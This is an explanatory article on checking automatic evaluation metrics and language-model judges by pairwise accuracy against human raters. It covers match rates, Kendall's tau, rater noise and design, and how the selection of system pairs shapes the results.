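# Checking Evaluation Metrics by Whether They Pick the Same Winner as Human Raters

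## What the test is and why it compares pairs of systems

An automatic evaluation metric scores the output of a language system, such as a translation program, a summarizer or a chatbot, without a human reader. Some metrics are formulas that count the words an output shares with a human-written reference text. Others, known as language-model judges, are models prompted to score an output or choose the better of two. People use metrics because human ratings are slow and expensive, but the scores are useful only if they reflect how human readers would have judged the outputs. Researchers call testing for this agreement meta-evaluation. One common form compares two systems and checks only whether the one that does better on the metric is also the one a group of human raters prefers.

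Here, a system is a model or model version whose outputs are being evaluated. An item is one input (such as a prompt, sentence or document) and a system's output for it. The match rate, which most papers call pairwise accuracy, is the share of system pairs for which the metric gives the same winner as the human raters.

### Why a metric needs checking

The best-known cautionary example is BLEU, a 2002 metric that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. It became the default in machine translation research and remained so for about two decades, long after better metrics existed. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) looked for harm from this reliance on BLEU at Microsoft, where developers had sent a new model to human raters only if its BLEU score had gone up. The paper checked twelve metrics against human ratings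 on two groups of system pairs. BLEU agreed with the raters more often than any other metric on pairs of a Microsoft model and its predecessor, but ranked tenth on pairs of a Microsoft model and another company's system, which had not been selected using BLEU.

Their explanation is that the in-house comparison made BLEU look more accurate than it was, because the raters never saw the models it had wrongly scored low. If so, Microsoft rejected models that people would have preferred. They acknowledge that the evidence is indirect. Nobody had people rate the rejected models, and the in-house pairs may simply have been easy to rank, since nearly every metric did well on them.

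Developers can also build a metric into the system that it will later score. Some translation systems produce many candidate translations and output the one that a metric scores highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) gives metric-based rankings for WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. It warns that these rankings may favour systems that choose their output this way and that the human ranking will supersede them. A metric that works for one task may also fail on a similar one. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), BLEU matched human judgments moderately well for translations from Esperanto into Spanish, but did little better than chance for translations from Spanish into Esperanto.

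Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, point out that WMT's yearly check identifies the metrics that later research adopts, and that those metrics shape the next generation of translation systems. Both the metrics and the systems therefore inherit any bias in the check. The metrics that need checking also now vary widely in kind. The baselines that WMT (2026) announced for its 2026 task range from BLEU to GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model.

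### Agreement on items and agreement on systems

Item-level agreement is how often a metric and a human prefer the same one of two individual outputs. Agreement about systems is a different quantity, because averaging comes first. The set-up in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) is a grid of $N$ systems by $L$ inputs, with a human score and a metric score in every cell. Write $h_{ij}$ for the human score of system $i$'s output on input $j$, and $m_{ij}$ for the metric's score of the same output. The system scores are then usually plain averages:

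$$H_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} h_{ij}, \qquad M_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} m_{ij}$$

(BLEU is an exception on the metric side, since its system score comes from counts over the whole test set.)

A metric that is often wrong about individual items can still pick the better system when its results are averaged, provided it errs equally often whichever system wrote the better output. For example, suppose human raters prefer system A's output to system B's on 55% of items. A metric picks the same output as the raters on 70% of the items where they prefer A and 70% of the items where they prefer B. It then scores A's output higher on 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 52% of items. This lead is smaller than the one the raters gave A, but with enough items the metric will still rank A first.

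A biased judge might pick the same output as the raters on 90% of items, with all its mistakes favouring B, perhaps because B writes longer answers and the judge rewards length. A's win rate under that judge is 55% minus 10%, or 45%, so the judge picks B as the winner. The judge with far better item-level agreement therefore gets the winner wrong, and collecting more items will only make the wrong result look more certain.

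Real metrics can also perform differently on whole systems than on individual items. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report that large language models did well at scoring whole systems, but older metrics that use a reference translation beat them on individual items. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five language-model judges re-judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Every judge had low item-level agreement with the votes, and the median Cohen's κ was 0.22 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

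Those same verdicts produced very different rankings of the nine chatbots, from nearly the human ranking to not much better than random order. Judges with somewhat higher κ tended to produce better rankings, so item-level agreement was of some use as a guide. But Claude Haiku 4.5 produced one of the two best rankings with a κ of only 0.27, and anyone who had seen that number alone would probably have discarded it as a judge.

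Organisers of shared tasks tend to report how well a metric judges individual translations separately from how well it judges whole systems. For example, the *Speech Translation Metrics track* at IWSLT, a conference on spoken-language translation, uses one measure for how well a metric picks the best translation of a single source and another for how well it ranks the participating systems.

### The match rate and an invented example

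The definition in use today comes from Kocmi and Federmann's 2021 study at Microsoft. For each pair of systems, subtract one system's human score from the other's, do the same with the metric's scores, and see whether the two differences have the same sign:

$$\text{match rate} = \frac{\left|\{\text{pairs with } \operatorname{sign}(\Delta_{\text{metric}}) = \operatorname{sign}(\Delta_{\text{human}})\}\right|}{\left|\{\text{all system pairs}\}\right|}$$

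The test uses only the sign of each difference, not its size. The metric doesn't need a numerical scale either. For a language-model judge that only picks winners, the sign comes from whether a system's win rate is above or below one half, as in Han and Kim.

In this invented example, five systems, A to E, answered the same inputs. Human raters scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a metric scored them on its own scale.

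| System | Human mean | Metric mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 78 |
| B | 4.1 | 80 |
| C | 3.6 | 70 |
| D | 3.5 | 74 |
| E | 2.4 | 61 |

Five systems make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. Each difference below is the left system's score minus the right system's score.

| Pair | Human difference | Metric difference | Same winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | +0.1 | −2 | no |
| A, C | +0.6 | +8 | yes |
| A, D | +0.7 | +4 | yes |
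| A, E | +1.8 | +17 | yes |
| B, C | +0.5 | +10 | yes |
| B, D | +0.6 | +6 | yes |
| B, E | +1.7 | +19 | yes |
| C, D | +0.1 | −4 | no |
| C, E | +1.2 | +9 | yes |
| D, E | +1.1 | +13 | yes |

The metric reverses A and B, and also C and D. It orders the other eight pairs correctly, so the match rate is 8 of 10, or 80%.

Many papers report Kendall's τ instead, a rank correlation equal to the share of pairs that two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently. Without ties it carries the same information. If $P$ is the number of pairs and $C$ the number ordered alike, then $P - C$ pairs are ordered differently, and

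$$\tau = \frac{C - (P - C)}{P} = 2\,\frac{C}{P} - 1 = 2 \times \text{match rate} - 1$$

In the example, τ is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A metric that picked the winner of each pair at random would average a match rate of 50% and a τ of 0, so a match rate of 60% is only 10 percentage points better than chance. The equation doesn't hold when there are exact ties, but *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) points out that averages over many translations are rarely equal.

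The conversion makes published values of τ easier to interpret. Han and Kim's study had nine systems, which make 36 pairs. The two best judges each reached a τ of 0.889, which means they put 34 pairs in the same order as the human raters did. Two more judges had a τ of 0.667, or 30 pairs. The worst had 0.167, or 21 pairs, compared with an average of 18 from guessing.

When a tester pools pairs from several separate sets of systems, 2 × match rate − 1 gives the average of the sets' τ values, each weighted by its number of pairs. Kocmi and Federmann's team pooled 3,344 pairs from rating rounds that each compared two to four systems. They never paired systems from different rounds, because raters had not scored those under equal conditions. The twelve metrics they tested matched the raters on 69% to 83% of the pairs.

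### Why researchers moved from correlation to pairs

For most of its history, the yearly WMT exercise instead computed a correlation between the metric's system scores and the human ones. Up to 2014 the organisers used Spearman's correlation, which uses only the systems' ranks. They replaced it with Pearson's correlation, $r$, because many systems were almost equally good and Spearman's harshly penalised a metric for ordering them differently from the human raters. If each system is plotted as a point with its human and metric scores as coordinates, Pearson's measures how closely the points lie to a straight line.

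Pearson's correlation can be badly misleading when there are only ten or twenty systems. A system's influence on it grows with its distance from the average, so one or two very bad systems can determine the result. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed the WMT 2019 data after removing outliers, which they identified by how far a system's human score lay from the median. Two of the 22 English–German systems were outliers. YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation directly with the source sentence, had a correlation with the human scores of 0.92 over all 22 systems and −0.01 without the outliers. It gave very bad systems low scores, but its scores for the rest had no linear relation to the human scores.

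The same two systems made good and mediocre metrics look alike. Removing them lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.97 to 0.81 and that of ESIM, a trained neural metric, from 0.99 to 0.93, which widened the gap between the two metrics from 0.02 to 0.12. Outliers can also unfairly lower a metric's correlation. For English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave one poor system a very high score, and its correlation was −0.77 with that system included and 0.13 without it.

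Correlations computed over a small set of systems are unstable even without an outlier. Mathur and colleagues slid a window of four systems along the German–English ranking. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was −1 for the top four systems and 1 for the systems in places 2 to 5, even though the two windows share three systems.

The invented data show a mild outlier effect. Pearson's $r$ over all five systems is 0.96, and E alone supplies about two thirds of the covariance. Without E, $r$ is 0.83. The match rate limits E's influence because each pair counts once, however wide the gap, and E appears in only four of the ten pairs. Removing E still lowers the match rate from 80% to 67%, with the metric right on 4 of the remaining 6 pairs.

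Differences in scale were another reason for the change. Kocmi and colleagues wanted to pool results across many languages, but found that several neural metrics had different score ranges in different languages. A two-point gap might be large for translation into English and small for translation out of it, and a correlation over the pooled differences would treat the two gaps as equal. The sign of a difference does not depend on the scale, so signs can be pooled across languages.

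Probably the most influential argument for comparing pairs is that this is how researchers use metrics. Mathur and colleagues observe that researchers compare a metric's scores for two systems and conclude that the new architecture is better or that the result is worth publishing. In *GEMBA-MQM*, which presents a metric that prompts GPT-4 to mark translation errors, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) call choosing between systems the main use of automatic metrics and give the decision to deploy a new model as an example. An $r$ of 0.9 is of very little help with that decision, whereas a match rate of 80% means that, on pairs like those in the test, the metric would have picked the raters' choice four times out of five.

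WMT's organisers still gave Pearson's correlation half the weight when they scored metrics in 2023. Kocmi and Federmann objected that one language pair had only 12 systems and that metric and human scores were not guaranteed to have a linear relation.

The match rate counts all errors equally, however close the two systems are. In the example, the metric's two errors both involve systems that the raters put 0.1 apart on a five-point scale, but each lowers the match rate as much as declaring E better than A would have. WMT abandoned Spearman's correlation in 2014 for more or less this reason, and the match rate brought the problem back. The match rate is also coarse, because with ten pairs it can take only eleven values, so different metrics will often get identical results. In 2024 WMT adopted soft pairwise accuracy as its official measure for systems, a variant that compares how confident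 the metric and the humans are about each pair.

### What a tester has to decide

The 80% in the example depends on choices that the invented table leaves out. These include who the raters were, what they were told to look for and how many read each answer. A different group of raters might have put B above A. The choice of systems also matters, since the same metric would have scored 67% without E. So does the method for turning item scores into a winner, including how it handles scores that are equal or nearly equal.

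After collecting the scores, the tester needs to know how much the match rate would change with other systems or other items. Ten pairs formed from five systems overlap, so they hold less information than ten independent pairs would. The tester must also decide whether a gap of 0.1 between the human scores for A and B is enough to name a winner, or whether the winner of that pair should be treated as unknown. Using a language model as the judge requires further decisions, such as which answer to show it first. All of this must be settled before anyone can say how a developer may use a metric with an 80% match rate to compare two systems without human raters.

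## Getting a human verdict that is reliable enough to test against

The human verdict behind a match rate is only an estimate, because a limited number of people read a limited number of outputs. Before concluding that the metric in the invented example wrongly ranked B above A, a tester needs to know how likely the raters were to get that pair right.

### Scores, marked errors and side-by-side choices

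The simplest rating is a direct score for one output, like the 1-to-5 ratings in the example. In 2017, WMT adopted a version called Direct Assessment, in which a rater scores each translation from 0 to 100.

Error marking takes longer. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator highlights each error and records its type and severity, and a fixed formula converts the marks into penalty points. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) assigned 1 point to most minor errors, 5 to a major one and 25 to a passage too garbled to mark up, in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. The system with the lowest average penalty wins. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a lighter version, the annotator marks errors as minor or major without naming their type, then gives a score from 0 to 100. WMT used ESA in 2026 to evaluate 48 systems, according to *In the Blind* (2026).

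Side-by-side comparison doesn't require a rating scale. The rater sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one, as voters on Chatbot Arena do.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three evaluation designs on five pairs of systems for Chinese–English and five for English–German. Professional translators did ordinary MQM on one translation at a time, MQM on two translations side by side, and a plain side-by-side choice with five options, ranging from the first translation being "much better" to the second being "much better". The same three people judged each translation under all three designs, though they did the ordinary MQM a year before the other two.

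When two systems made the same error, raters using ordinary MQM, who saw one translation at a time, marked it consistently only 27% of the time for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. With side-by-side MQM, where raters saw the translations together, this rose to 68% and 79%. A rater who penalises one system for an error but misses it in the other records a difference that doesn't exist, which probably explains why ordinary MQM also produced the fewest ties. Agreement between raters was low throughout, with Krippendorff's α (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) ranging from 0.22 for ordinary MQM in Chinese–English to 0.36 for side-by-side MQM in English–German.

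Even so, all three designs gave the same winner on nine of the ten system pairs. The exception was a pair of online translation services, where both forms of MQM favoured one and the plain choice favoured the other by a margin that chance could easily produce. At the usual 5% significance level, the plain choice separated eight of the ten pairs and each form of MQM separated six, which gives little support to Song and colleagues' warning that plain choices, with their many ties, may miss small differences. The plain choice also took about 60% less time per output than ordinary MQM, whereas side-by-side MQM took about 20% more. Ten pairs are not many, but the plain choice looks like the better option for a tester who needs only a winner.

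Raters can also score several outputs on one screen. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professionals mark errors in English–Japanese translations and score them, one to four at a time. Showing three instead of one cut the time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds and the average difference between two raters' scores from 20 points to 17. A translation's position on the screen hardly affected its score, and a stronger translation beside it had only a very small effect.

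The published averages also suggest how much layout can matter. They cover ten systems (counting a human translator as one), which make 45 pairs. In four of those pairs, scoring one translation at a time gives a different winner from scoring three at a time. A metric that perfectly reproduced one set of averages would therefore match the other on 91% of pairs. In each of the four pairs, the two systems' averages were within 1.5 points of each other, out of 100, when raters saw one translation at a time.

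### The same inputs and the same raters

Some raters are much harsher than others, even among trained professionals. In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese–English data, the most lenient of six translators gave an average penalty of 3.5 points and the harshest gave 6.3. The best and worst machine translation systems averaged 5.0 and 5.9, a gap of only 0.8 points before rounding. Part of the spread between translators may come from the documents each one received, but a system rated mostly by the most lenient translator would still have had a large advantage. Freitag and colleagues avoided this by having each translator rate all ten systems on the same documents.

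Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, measured how much it helps to have the same rater score all systems' outputs for an input. They collected nearly 140,000 MQM ratings, with three raters for every output, and drew from them many simulated studies of the same systems. They then estimated the probability that every significant difference in one study would point the same way in a repeat. For English–German, using the same rater for each input roughly doubled that probability compared with assigning outputs without constraints. Giving each rater an equal number of outputs from every system, but for different inputs, helped less, because it cancels a rater's general harshness but not, for example, a strong dislike of how one kind of text is translated.

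If the ratings already exist, a tester can correct for some raters being harsher than others by subtracting each rater's average from their scores and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. Riley and colleagues recommend this only weakly, because it helped most in studies that had assigned work to raters badly.

Riley and colleagues found that, for a fixed budget, it is better to collect one rating for each input than two ratings for each of half as many inputs. A second rating reduces only the noise from the rater, whereas a new input also reduces the noise from the choice of inputs. WMT's 2026 evaluation mostly follows this pattern. *In the Blind* reports more than one round of annotation for only 19% of the combinations of passage and system. Riley and colleagues used experienced professional raters, though, and the best way to divide the budget could be different with untrained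 ones.

### How often the raters would pick the wrong system

Suppose that A really is better than B by 0.1, that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and that each system receives 100 independent ratings. Each system's average then has a standard error of 0.1, and the gap between the two averages has a standard error of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. This is larger than the gap itself. In general, for a true gap $\delta$, a standard deviation $\sigma$ and $n$ ratings per system, the probability $h$ that the human verdict names the better system is approximately

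$$h = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For A and B, this is Φ(0.71), or 76%. About one study in four would declare B the winner.

| Ratings per system | Right winner, true gap 0.1 | Right winner, true gap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64% | 96% |
| 100 | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 400 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 540 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Requiring the gap between A and B to be statistically significant is much stricter than requiring it to have the right sign. The tester needs about 2,600 ratings per system for a 95% chance that the gap is significant at the 5% level.

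These figures assume the ratings of A and B are independent. When one rater scores both systems on the same input, the two scores tend to be correlated, because some inputs are hard and some raters are harsh. If the correlation is $\rho$, the number of ratings needed is multiplied by $1-\rho$. With a correlation of 0.5, getting the right sign 95% of the time would take about 270 ratings per system instead of 540.

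An unreliable human verdict limits the score that any metric can get. Let $a$ be the probability that the metric names the truly better system. The metric and the raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent,

$$P(\text{agree}) = ah + (1-a)(1-h)$$

A perfect metric has $a = 1$, so it would agree with the raters on A and B with probability $h$, or about 76% of the time. A metric that is right 90% of the time would agree about 71% of the time. The independence assumption can fail, for example when the raters and the metric both favour longer answers. They will then pick the same wrong winners, and their agreement can exceed $h$.

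Close pairs are common. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, analysed 4,004 comparisons from Microsoft, each with about 600 direct scores per system. They estimated how far apart two systems' scores had to be for 95% of comparisons to reach significance. For English–French this was 3.8 points out of 100, but the median gap was 1.2. Most of the budget went to comparisons that ended without a clear winner. They suggest testing for significance at a few preset points and stopping early on the easy pairs, which made the ratings up to 27% more efficient in their simulations.

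Summarization studies often have far fewer ratings. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) reports that they usually sample 50 to 100 summaries. Samples of that size had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between systems only when the systems were more than 5 points apart on ROUGE-1 recall, which measures the words a summary shares with a reference. When systems were 1 to 2 points apart, the chance was about 20% with 100 summaries and about 50% with 500.

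### Noisy people and biased metrics

A metric with a small bias can identify the better of two systems more often than a small human study does. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) defines a system's true quality as the average of infinitely many human judgments. The average of a finite sample is an unbiased estimate of that quality, but it is noisy, so the gap between two systems varies from study to study around the true gap. A metric's bias may make its gap wrong, but the gap changes little when the metric is run again on new inputs.

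They split the probability that the metric and the raters disagree on a pair into three parts:

$$P(\text{disagree}) = c_0 \cdot \text{noise} + \text{bias} + c_1 \cdot \text{variance}$$

Noise is the probability that the human verdict is wrong, or $1-h$. Bias is 0 if the metric usually picks the better system and 1 if it usually picks the worse one. Variance is the probability that the metric departs from its usual choice on a new sample of inputs. Such departures add errors if the metric is usually right and remove them if it is usually wrong, so $c_1$ is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Noise is multiplied by $c_0 = 2a - 1$.

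Wei and Jia could not rerun every human study hundreds of times, so they used the bootstrap, which simulates new studies by resampling the existing data with replacement. They applied it to 1,324 pairs of translation systems from WMT 2016–2019 and 136 pairs of summarizers. The results below are averages over pairs, in percentage points. BERTScore compares an output with a reference using a neural network's representations of the words.

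| Metric and task | Observed error | From noise | From bias | From variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, translation | 10.2 | 0.3 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| BLEU, translation | 14.1 | 0.8 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| ROUGE, summarization | 29.6 | −0.6 | 29.4 | 0.8 |

Bias accounts for nearly all of the error, so running these metrics on more inputs would barely improve them. Surprisingly, noise added only 0.3 points to BERTScore's error, even though a metric that always named the truly better system would still have disagreed with the raters on 4.7% of the translation pairs.

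The multiplier $c_0$ explains the difference. On a close pair the raters are unreliable, but the metric is often close to chance too. Its $a$ is near one half and $c_0$ is near zero, so noise in the human verdict has little effect on agreement. When the metric clearly favors one side, the raters usually do as well, so their verdict contains little noise.

The five-system example shows how this fits with large noise on close pairs. If the human means in the table are the true means and each system gets 100 ratings, the raters would almost never get the eight wide-gap pairs wrong, and would get each of the two close pairs right 76% of the time. A perfect metric would have an expected match rate of (8 + 2 × 0.76) / 10, or about 95%. The example's metric reverses both close pairs, so it matches the raters on those pairs only when the raters are wrong. Its expected match rate is (8 + 2 × 0.24)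 / 10, or about 85%, although its true accuracy is 80%. A metric that ordered the two close pairs at random would average 90% with or without noise.

Noise therefore lowers the scores of good metrics and raises those of bad ones, and in an average over many pairs much of this cancels out. It still matters for anyone choosing between metrics. In the example, the perfect metric is truly 20 points better than the other one, but the expected difference in their match rates is only about 10. The ceiling of 95% also depends on eight of the ten pairs being easy, and would be far lower if a tester compared only strong systems. (Some testers drop pairs without a significant human difference, which raises the ceiling but changes the question.)

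Wei and Jia also estimated how many human judgments it takes to match a metric. Averaged over the WMT pairs, BERTScore named the better system as often as a human study with 600 judgments per system. They also imagined a perfect annotator, who gives every output the average score that unlimited ordinary raters would give it. BERTScore matched 300 judgments per system from this annotator. In summarization, no metric came close to the expert raters at any number of judgments.

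Even the perfect annotator needs to make many judgments, because outputs vary in quality and the sample may happen to suit one system. In the 2019 data, the ratings had a standard deviation of 28.8 points on a 100-point scale, and it would still have been 19.3 if the raters had never disagreed. Detecting a 1-point difference between two systems would take at least 10,000 judgments from the perfect annotator. Ordinary annotators would need about 2.2 times as many, or more than 20,000. The top five Chinese–English systems in 2019 were less than 3 points apart.

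### Human annotators ranked among the metrics

Testers often judge a metric by whether it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) applies this test to language models that grade the accuracy of answers. The human raters' average agreement was a Cohen's κ of 0.80, and a model counts as human-like if its average is within one standard deviation of that. Models come closer to human agreement on some criteria than on others. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. For task quality, the correlation between models and people was 88% of the correlation between people. For two more subjective criteria, it was only 58% and 66%.

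In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) added human annotators to WMT's ranking of metrics. They used seven test sets from 2020 to 2024 on which separate groups of annotators had rated the same translations. They treated one group's MQM ratings as the truth and scored the other groups and the metrics against them. No annotator could belong to two groups, since that would have inflated the agreement between the groups.

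For English–German in 2020, another group of MQM annotators clearly beat the best metric on soft pairwise accuracy, scoring 96% to its 87%. On the 2023 data, GEMBA-MQM scored 95%, level with two MQM groups at 93% to 94%, while a further MQM group and two ESA groups scored 89% to 90%. For English–Spanish in 2024, the metric CometKiwi-XXL scored 86% and the ESA annotators 80%.

Proietti and colleagues think it is too early to call this human parity. Some of the annotation may be poor. Most of the human groups in the 2023 English–German data fell into the same statistical cluster as BLEU, although only 145 passages had ratings from every group. The test sets may also be too easy. A metric that assesses only a translation's fluency ranked level with the ESA annotators in 2024, so the systems may have differed mainly in small matters of style. They also suspect that their measure for individual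 translations is unfair to people, because it favours continuous scores and people give discrete ones. A metric may also rank highly because it has learned the habits of the raters whose scores are used as the ground truth.

Agreement between human groups is a useful comparison, but it isn't the highest score a metric can reach. Two independent groups that are each right with probability $h$ agree with probability $h^2 + (1-h)^2$, which is only 64% when $h$ is 76%, as for A and B. A metric that is right 80% of the time would agree with either group about 66% of the time, which is more often than the groups agree with each other. This would make the metric more accurate than one noisy study of 100 ratings per system, but a larger study could still be much more accurate than the metric.

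### Experts, crowdworkers or users

Collecting more ratings brings the average closer to what a particular kind of rater thinks, which does not help if that is the wrong kind of rater. Wei and Jia assume that the WMT raters, a mixture of crowdworkers and researchers, are unbiased, but note that professional linguists might rank the systems differently.

Freitag and colleagues tested this on WMT's 2020 data. One group of professional translators did MQM, while another group and a set of crowdworkers gave direct scores from 0 to 6. The table shows how many pairs have the same winner under each rating as under MQM, using the published system rankings, which include human translations.

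| Ratings compared with MQM | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's original ratings | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowdworkers, scores from 0 to 6 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Professionals, scores from 0 to 6 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |

The professionals reached almost the same verdicts whether they marked errors (MQM) or just gave a score. For Chinese–English, the only difference was one tie in the scores. WMT's original Chinese–English ratings, which came from crowdworkers, agreed with the professionals no better than chance. They ranked a human translation last, while MQM ranked it second. Most automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than WMT's raters did.

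Freitag and colleagues mainly blame inexperienced raters, but the English–German column suggests that the rating design mattered too. WMT's English–German raters were researchers and translators, yet crowdworkers agreed with MQM on far more pairs of systems than those raters did. The crowdworkers scored every passage for every system, whereas WMT collected less than half a rating per passage on average and rated different systems on different documents.

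The same data may show metrics and raters sharing a bias. For Chinese–English, BLEU and four similarly simple metrics had an average τ of 0.51 with WMT's ratings but 0.34 with MQM, while metrics as a whole agreed better with MQM. WMT's crowdworkers judged each translation by comparing it with a human reference, as these simple metrics do. With so few systems, the difference could be due to chance.

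Expert ratings are expensive. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a study needs 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English to reach an expected τ of 0.9 with the full MQM ranking, equivalent to a match rate of 95%. Experts can also disagree about what makes a translation good. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that different evaluation methods produce inconsistent rankings, and argues that any single score favours some aspects of quality over others. In its results, machine translation now beats the human reference on accuracy, whereas the professionals in Freitag and colleagues' study ranked every human translation above every machine system.

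Users may be the right judges of a chatbot, since a developer usually wants to know which model they will prefer. They bring their own questions and know whether an answer was useful to them. But they may miss factual errors that an expert would catch, so a metric that matches their votes may not pick the more accurate system.

### Raters whose standards change

Users' standards can also rise while the systems stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all comparing fixed model versions. Voters could pick either answer, call a tie or say that both were bad. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17% overall and rose by 1.7 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. It rose in all 14 pairs that had enough votes in both years.

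The rise remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, so harder questions don't seem to explain it. A change in who voted doesn't fully explain it either. The same voters, as far as network addresses can identify them, became harsher over time. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher on their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. The data cannot show whether people expected more or just read more closely.

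Choices between two answers were much steadier, though the evidence for this comes mainly from 2024. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend that year. It had fallen during 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of models.

This makes it risky to compare direct scores from different periods. At the 2024 rate, the share of "both are bad" votes would have been about 11 points higher for a pair of models judged in July than for an equally good pair judged in January. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by estimating it from other unchanged models, which cut the average monthly rise for 18 frequently judged models from 1.4 points to 0.2. A tester who adds a sixth system to the example a year later should likewise have the new raters score some of the old answers, because the old averages for A to E may reflect a more lenient standard.

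## Choosing which pairs of systems to compare

The match rate depends on which pairs of systems the tester includes. In the five-system example, the metric picks the raters' winner in all eight pairs whose human scores differ by at least 0.5, and in neither of the two pairs whose scores differ by 0.1. Its match rate is therefore 100% on the wide gaps, 0% on the narrow ones and 80% on all ten pairs.

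Other selections that look just as reasonable give different results. If E is a baseline and the tester compares each of the other systems only with E, the metric is right all 4 times. If the tester compares each system with the next one down in the human ranking (A with B, B with C, C with D, D with E), the metric is right 2 times out of 4, which is no better than guessing.

The overall rate is an average of the rates on easy and hard pairs, weighted by how many of each there are. If a share $s$ of the pairs is easy,

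$$\text{match rate} = s \cdot r_{\text{easy}} + (1-s) \cdot r_{\text{hard}}$$

The match rate here is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 0% = 80%. Suppose the tester adds a sixth system that both the raters and the metric place far below E. This adds five easy pairs and raises the match rate to 13 of 15, or 87%, although the metric is no better than before.

The share of easy pairs can change which of two metrics looks better. Suppose another metric ranks the systems A, C, B, D, E. It orders both close pairs correctly but reverses B and C, which the raters put 0.5 apart. This new metric scores 90% on all ten pairs, compared with 80% for the original, but on the pairs with wide gaps it scores 87.5%, compared with 100%. If a share $s$ of the pairs are easy, the original metric scores $s$ and the new one scores $0.875s + (1-s)$, so the original scores higher whenever $s$ is greater than 8/9.

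### What dropping the close pairs does to real metrics

In a 2021 Microsoft study, Kocmi and colleagues computed match rates on all 3,344 of their system pairs and then on smaller sets where the human preference was clearer. For the smaller sets, they kept a pair only if a Wilcoxon signed-rank test found a significant difference between the two systems' human scores. This test checks whether the raters' scores for the same sentences consistently favour one system. The table gives the results for three of the twelve metrics. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings, and Prism-src is a neural metric that needs only the source sentence and the translation, not a reference. The last row is derived from the study's other figures and does not appear in the study itself.

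| Pairs included | Number of pairs | COMET | BLEU | Prism-src |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 83.4% | 74.6% | 73.4% |
| Human difference significant, p below 0.05 | 1,717 | 96.5% | 88.2% | 85.3% |
| Human difference significant, p below 0.001 | 1,176 | 99.2% | 94.6% | 88.9% |
| p between 0.05 and 0.001 | 541 | 90.6% | 74.3% | 77.4% |
| Not significant (computed) | 1,627 | about 70% | about 60% | about 61% |

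The last row for COMET comes from subtraction. COMET has about 2,789 matches on all 3,344 pairs (83.4%) and about 1,657 on 1,717 of them (96.5%), which leaves 1,132 matches on the other 1,627 pairs, or 70%. The same subtraction for BLEU leaves 980 matches, or 60%.

Nearly half of the pairs had no significant difference in human ratings, so COMET's overall accuracy of 83.4% is close to a plain average of its accuracy on the pairs with a significant difference (96.5%) and on the rest (70%). Someone could truthfully report COMET's accuracy on this dataset as 83%, 97% or 99%, depending on which pairs they include.

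The rates in the last row understate how good the metrics are, because the raters' verdicts on such pairs are unreliable. If the raters had a 75% chance of picking the better system in each pair, and their errors were independent of the metric's, COMET's match rate of 70% would mean that it was right 90% of the time, and BLEU's 60% would mean that it was right 70% of the time. The raters' true reliability on these pairs is unknown, so this example shows only how large the correction could be.

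### Why testers prefer clear gaps

When the raters clearly prefer one system, a mismatch is almost certainly the metric's mistake. This is the main reason for dropping close pairs, and Kocmi and colleagues used only the 1,717 significant pairs to compare languages and types of text. They also found that the twelve metrics rank in the same order on all pairs, on pairs significant at the 5% level and on pairs significant at the 1% level, so dropping close pairs did not change which metric looked best.

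Kocmi and colleagues say that the order also holds in the middle band, with p between 0.05 and 0.001, but their figures don't quite support this. Prism-src ranks eleventh of twelve on all pairs and seventh in the middle band. It matches human raters about as often as BLEU overall, but 3 points more often in the middle band and nearly 6 points less often on the clearest pairs. A single match rate would not show these differences. Prism-src gets 11% of the clearest pairs wrong, which neither noisy ratings nor small differences between systems can explain. Kocmi and colleagues trace its problems mainly to translation into English.

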